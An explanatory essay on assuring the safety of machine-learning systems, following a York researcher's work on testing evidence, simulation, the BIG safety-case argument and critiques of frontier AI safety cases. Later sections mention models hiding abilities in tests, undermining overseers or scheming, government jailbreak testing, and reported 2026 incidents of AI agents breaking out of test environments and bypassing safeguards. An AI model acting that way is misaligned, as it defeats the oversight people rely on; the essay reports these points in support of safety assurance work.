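Testing gives the most direct evidence of a failure rate, but demonstrating a very low rate takes many trials. If a component fails in any one trial with probability p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the component's failure rate is below about 3/n.

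Suppose a detector may miss a pedestrian in at most 1 of every 10,000 encounters. To support that limit, testers would need about 30,000 encounters with no misses, or about 47,000 in total if they saw one miss. A limit of one in a million would require about three million encounters without a miss.

The trials also have to be independent and representative of real use. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but many show the same people in the same light, so they amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. This is one reason benchmark scores are hard to interpret. Bloomfield and colleagues identify a technical problem in relating scores on standard image sets to failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the vehicle relies on the sensor.

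A new version of the model weakens the evidence further, because the trials tested a different function. Engineers can reuse the old results only if they can argue that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. They face the same problem when they move an unchanged model to another city or climate. The Adelard team expected autonomous systems to be updated more often than usual, and its templates require separate arguments that the system meets its requirements at deployment and will continue to meet them. Simon Burton's November 2026 talk for the Safety Critical Systems Club lists poor scalability of traditional statistical testing among the gaps in assurance.

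### Simulation and the Luffy AI drone

Simulation lets developers run many trials cheaply, including some that would be too dangerous to stage. The value of these trials depends on how closely the simulation matches reality. *2.7 Using simulation*, guidance from her university, the University of York, requires a match close enough for the intended use. To simulate sensing, for example, developers need data that closely match the real sensors' raw data and an accurate model of environmental effects.

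Ryan Conmy worked on this problem with the company Luffy AI, using an ML-based flight controller for drones that inspect offshore wind farms. Their 2024 paper, *Bridging the Reality Gap*, takes its title from the engineers' term for the difference between simulated and real behaviour. The project applied AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a reward. This extended the method, since Hawkins and colleagues had focused on supervised learning and said only that reinforcement learning might also benefit.

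When developers train and test a drone's controller in the same simulator, a fault in the simulator can affect both the training and the tests. If the simulated gusts around a turbine are too gentle, the controller may learn to fly too close to the blades and still pass every simulated test. The developers therefore need evidence from outside the simulator, such as wind measurements and real flights, that it represents the wind and the drone's response well enough.

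In her University of York interview, she describes the project as a real-world demonstration of AMLAS for reinforcement learning. She says it highlighted the challenges of assuring the controller across enough hazardous scenarios and finding a regulatory framework that would allow its deployment. More simulated flights could help with the scenarios if they include the right hazards, but a regulator could not determine from them how many are enough. She also warns about synthetic data, which developers generate to represent rare and difficult situations. She says recent research has found that generative AI trained on its own output can develop catastrophic problems that the usual metrics do not detect.

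### Standards and sufficient evidence

There are more than 400 AI standards but little consensus on good practice for safe ML, so developers can't rely on having followed an accepted method. Ryan and colleagues conclude that developers will need a strong case that they exercised due diligence in reducing risk.

They give a legal reason for this. In a complex negligence case, lawyers may use industry standards and expert evidence to establish what duties a developer had and whether the developer neglected them. Published guidance can even decide the case. Developers who assessed the risks, set up safety procedures and followed the relevant guidelines can argue that it would be unreasonable to hold them liable. This argument does not help under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault. A record of defeaters could support the defence if the team answered them, but could damage it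 if the team recorded a serious doubt and then ignored it.

Many standards and guidelines classify machines by their "level" of autonomy. The Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars runs from no automation to full automation. McDermid and colleagues, including Ryan Conmy, doubt that such labels are useful and prefer to focus on risk. A slow shuttle on a closed site, for example, may be more autonomous than a car with driver assistance on a motorway but much less dangerous. They recommend analysing which functions the person and the machine each perform. Safety engineers also need to know how likely drivers are to keep watching the road when the car's level of autonomy requires it.

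Even with a focus on risk, the York methods do not specify how much evidence is enough. The same paper points to published examples as a guide, but an example shows only what one team provided, not whether less would have been acceptable. The 3/n rule gives a number of trials once someone has chosen a tolerable failure rate, but it can't establish whether those trials were representative. Leaving the amount of evidence unspecified is a weakness by Ryan Conmy's own test of pragmatism, since developers can't budget for a safety case if they don't know how much evidence an assessor will want.

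The working group that she chaired aims to produce clear guidance on managing autonomous systems where safety is at stake. According to the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, current standards do not adequately address the safety challenges of autonomy, many of which look similar across industries. The group's main document, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, is in its third version, and the group calls it a first step towards "Recognised Good Practice".

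McDermid and colleagues, including Ryan Conmy, say that frameworks such as the club's guidelines generally lack objective criteria for judging compliance. Ryan Conmy had chaired the group that produced the guidelines, and her criticism is consistent with treating them as a first step. She and her co-authors see an urgent need for consensus because companies are already deploying autonomous systems more widely in several fields, and differing local rules would add cost and complexity for developers and regulators.

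## How far the approach reaches general-purpose AI

The diabetes predictor, the road-sign detector and the drone's flight controller each perform one task. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, can perform many, and its developers often don't know what larger system it will be built into. Researchers call the most capable of these models "frontier models".

In a footnote to their white paper on evidencing responsibility, Ryan and colleagues limit the work to systems whose AI functions serve a specific purpose, which excludes frontier models. They think problems such as many hands may also arise with frontier models, and they note that engineers may use these models to write code or review safety data. But they assume "for now" that no frontier model is the main decision-maker inside a safety-critical system. In their conclusions, they call the work only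 "potentially generalisable" to frontier AI.

That assumption may not hold for long. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, report that engineers have put general-purpose AI into clinical assistants that talk to patients and into software that explains a self-driving car's decisions in real time. The University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) reports that her centre won a £460,000 grant to study, in simulation, how developers could safely use frontier models in fully self-driving systems.

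### The BIG argument

Ryan Conmy also co-wrote *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a safety case for AI of any capability, from a narrow classifier to a frontier model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. She is the fourth of seven authors, all from York.

A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy, fairness and people's control over their own lives. In one of the paper's examples, a robot helps people with limited mobility to dress at home. The robot has to monitor the user, who may be partly undressed, and a remote support team can check that it is working properly. Closer monitoring might prevent an injury but would be more intrusive, and the safety case should explain how the developers resolved this trade-off.

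An integrated argument connects the ethical, social and technical claims, so that a reader can trace a danger to people back to a decision about the model. One example is a program that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause serious harm. On the same cases, the program recommended a large change (more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses) 35% of the time, compared with 3% for clinicians.

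The team therefore added a penalty to the loss function used in training:

λ × max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

V is the recommended dose minus the previous one, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and increases for larger changes. The team also gave the model the relative change in dose as an input. After retraining, it recommended large changes in 8% of cases. That is a big improvement but still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so someone has to reduce it further or argue that it is acceptable.

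Making a grounded argument means following established safety practice. The work starts from hazards, takes account of the operating context and is proportionate to the risk.

The whole safety case has four kinds of argument.

| Argument | What it has to show | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The people affected share the benefits, the residual risks and any limits on their autonomy equitably | PRAISE, a York method for ethical arguments |
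| System | The whole system is safe enough throughout its life, inside and outside its operating context | SACE |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets the safety requirements that the system analysis gave it | AMLAS |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes | Early safety cases for frontier AI |

The ethics argument sits at the top. One or more system arguments support it, and each system argument is supported by arguments about the models inside that system. Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that answers patients' questions after surgery. If the assistant uses a language model as supplied, the general-purpose argument supports the system argument directly. If developers first adapt the model, for example by having it look up the hospital's guidelines, they write a purpose-specific argument for the adapted version and link it to the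 general-purpose argument for the original. Either way, the hospital still has to analyse the hazards of the whole service, such as the assistant wrongly reassuring a patient whose wound is infected.

### Why evidence about the model is not enough

In her University of York interview, Ryan Conmy explains how her centre differs from AI safety groups that concentrate purely on technical issues. She asks "what good is a robust AI algorithm" if nobody can ensure that it will stay safe as part of a larger system, or if society finds it unacceptable. In the BIG structure, the system argument covers safety within the larger system, and the ethics argument covers acceptability to society. If one group bore all the risk of a system and got none of the benefit, that would count against the ethics argument, however reliable the model was.

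The BIG paper contains a more general argument for this position. Its authors do not set it out in steps, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. Safety is a property of a system in a context, because the same behaviour can be harmless in one setting and deadly in another.
2. A general-purpose model has no single context, because its developers made it without a particular final system in mind.
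3. So evidence about the model alone cannot show that a particular use of it is safe.

The paper takes an example from Google DeepMind, which watches for models that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Habli and colleagues argue that a model cannot cause this kind of harm on its own, because the harm also requires a person with hostile intent and the resources to act on what the model provides. They conclude that talk of a dangerous "capability" often mixes facts about the model with assumptions about society, and that a safety case should separate them.

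The conclusion holds in this example, because a hospital can't tell from a model's passing a biology test whether it gives sound advice on wounds. But the example also shows that evidence about a model can apply more widely than the argument might suggest. If testers could establish that a model gives no useful help with biological weapons, that would remove one hazard from every use of it, whoever the users were. Although this hazard depends on a hostile user, a company that releases a model to millions of people has to plan for the worst plausible user, since some of them will be hostile.

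### Hazards that come before any application

Some hazards arise from a model's abilities or behaviour before anyone has chosen an application for it. A model that hides its abilities during tests, or undermines the people overseeing it, is a problem whether it is used in a hospital, a car or a laboratory. In the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*, Rough (2026) describes a related division among researchers, some of whom try to make the system reliable before release, while others stress that safety depends on where and how people use it.

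Habli and colleagues accept much of this objection. They compare such behaviour to a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several protections at once. In their view, developers should establish with high confidence that the model doesn't exhibit the behaviour, then assess the safety risk as soon as they know the context, rather than label the behaviour safe or unsafe in the abstract. Separating these steps is sensible, but it leaves a gap if a model can cause harm during training or testing.

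The literature on frontier safety cases begins from the objection. An influential early paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), sketched a case for a model then available to anyone with a free account, and treated this open-ended public access as the operating context. That answers the second premise of the York argument in a way, since the context is defined, but it is too broad for anyone to list the hazards within it.

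They therefore concentrated on catastrophe. In their sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a probability of 10⁻⁷ or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Testing alone could never support such a claim. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. The sketch relies instead on an "inability argument", which runs roughly as follows:

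- Experts identify capability red lines, meaning abilities a model would need in order to cause a catastrophe.
- Evaluators and outside testers try to make the model display those abilities, and fail.
- The developer adds a margin for improvements after release, such as better prompting or further training.
- Once the model has used up that margin, the developer must write a new safety case.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the user's or the model's intentions, but it stops working once a model crosses a red line. Buhl and colleagues expected this. They said developers of more dangerous systems would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm, and that nobody yet knew how to assure such systems reliably. They did not claim that even their sketch for existing models was sound.

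The BIG paper's general-purpose argument adapts a scheme by Joshua Clymer and colleagues. For each capability, the developer argues either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. These controls can include the model's own trustworthy behaviour, or oversight by other AI systems acting as advisers that the developers have reason to believe. Habli and colleagues also require developers to define "unacceptable outcome" and "credible" adviser. They discuss a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in which US government evaluators used jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) to obtain help with harmful requests. They conclude that a model's built-in safeguards are only one of several layers of protection that a safety case must justify.

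### The York critique

Some of Ryan Conmy's colleagues have since criticised frontier safety cases more sharply. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that frontier developers justify safety cases by pointing to aviation and nuclear power but leave out much of what those industries do. Ryan Conmy is not an author of this critique, though Habli and Morgan wrote the white paper with her.

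Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that many frontier safety cases begin when the model is finished, and so are close to being just a report that the developer looked for problems and found none. They want the case to start before training and continue until the developer withdraws the model. An aircraft, similarly, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence.

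They sketch how this might work for knowledge useful in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data contain some of that knowledge, and the dataset is too large for developers to remove it all, so they use human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this is imperfect, they also train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, including side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users. Unlike a test score, the record includes the developers' reasons for each step.

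The complaint applies less to Buhl and colleagues than to some others. They chose deployment as their main example, but also wrote that development teams could use a safety case throughout a system's life. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that passage and call it brief.

Their own proposals are hard to apply to the most extreme harms. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human life, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that Britain's "reasonably practicable" limit on the duty to reduce risk eases the problem. But no finite cost is grossly out of proportion to an infinite harm, so a developer who took the severity literally could never stop reducing the risk. Someone would have to put a finite value on the harm, or set a limit on its probability as Buhl and colleagues did.

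Measuring risk is also a problem. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the remaining scheming may count as residual risk. But a rate measured in tests is a good guide to risk only if the model behaves the same way outside them, which is doubtful for a model that schemes.

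The top claim in their worked example is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", with no particular use specified. So even critics who insist on context seem to need a general argument about the model for catastrophic hazards.

Safety cases also have less evidence behind them than their long use suggests. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory approach. They also cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Their use in other industries is therefore a weak reason for confidence in safety cases, though this doesn't mean frontier developers should do without them.

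Researchers outside York see a further difficulty, even with a well-defined use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover many of a model's capabilities after training, and that a supplier may update a model outside the control of the organisation using it. The hospital in the earlier example could write an excellent safety case in March and be running a different model in April. Habli and colleagues recommend monitoring and a safety case that changes with the system, but the hospital can't reassess a change it doesn't know about. It would need a fixed version of the model or a contract that guarantees notice of updates.

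Traditional safety engineers try to design danger out, but Habli and colleagues say this may be one of the hardest aims to achieve with frontier models because of how companies develop them. They suggest designing safety into the use of the model instead. An engineer can limit what a language model controls, check its outputs and provide a fallback, much as the Adelard guards do for a sensor. This works best when the engineer knows the system well, and it offers least protection against a model that is already dangerous in the developer's laboratory.

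### Her remarks in 2024 and events since

Ryan Conmy discussed the wider AI debate in the University of York interview, published in November 2024. She described a culture clash between safety engineering and AI, and said regulators were struggling to keep up. For example, she said, a regulator relying on the usual metrics could miss hidden faults in generative AI trained on its own output. A year later, participants at her centre's symposium were still calling for closer ties between the two cultures, according to the University of York. They also agreed that engineers should not use AI to develop safety arguments, because mistakes there could have serious consequences.

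She also said that safety engineers used to concentrate on physical injury but now also consider bias against disadvantaged groups, effects on mental health and "even existential risk". She did not dismiss existential risk, and said that people must train and use AI responsibly to prevent such harms. But she wanted the field to keep sight of immediate problems, such as misdiagnosis and accidents with autonomous vehicles, and not to focus too much on "the sci-fi Matrix scenario of pervasive AI".

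Two years later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reported that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents don't fit clearly on either side of her contrast, because they were immediate and real but came from the actions of general-purpose systems, not from a faulty diagnosis or a car that missed a pedestrian. They also make it hard to defend waiting to assess the risk until the deployment context is known.

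An engineer could still defend the context argument by treating the test environment as a context. It has an operator, a boundary and people outside who could be harmed, so it needs its own hazard analysis and safety case before anyone switches the agent on. That would fit Feakins and colleagues' demand for a safety case that covers development. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on training, containment and use before release among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It also found that developers don't have to provide safety evidence before release, and that nobody independently verifies their claims. Its findings on regulators support her. Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

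Ryan Conmy appears to have made no later public statement on existential risk or on the 2026 incidents. A blog post she co-wrote for the University of York in 2025 is about robots that inspect solar panels. The closest to an update is the BIG paper, which the Centre for Assuring Autonomy announced in March 2025. In it, she and her co-authors reject "unnecessary exceptionalism", including the habit of pitting catastrophic harms against other kinds. This position is more even-handed than the one in her interview, but it is a joint one, so her own priorities may not have changed.
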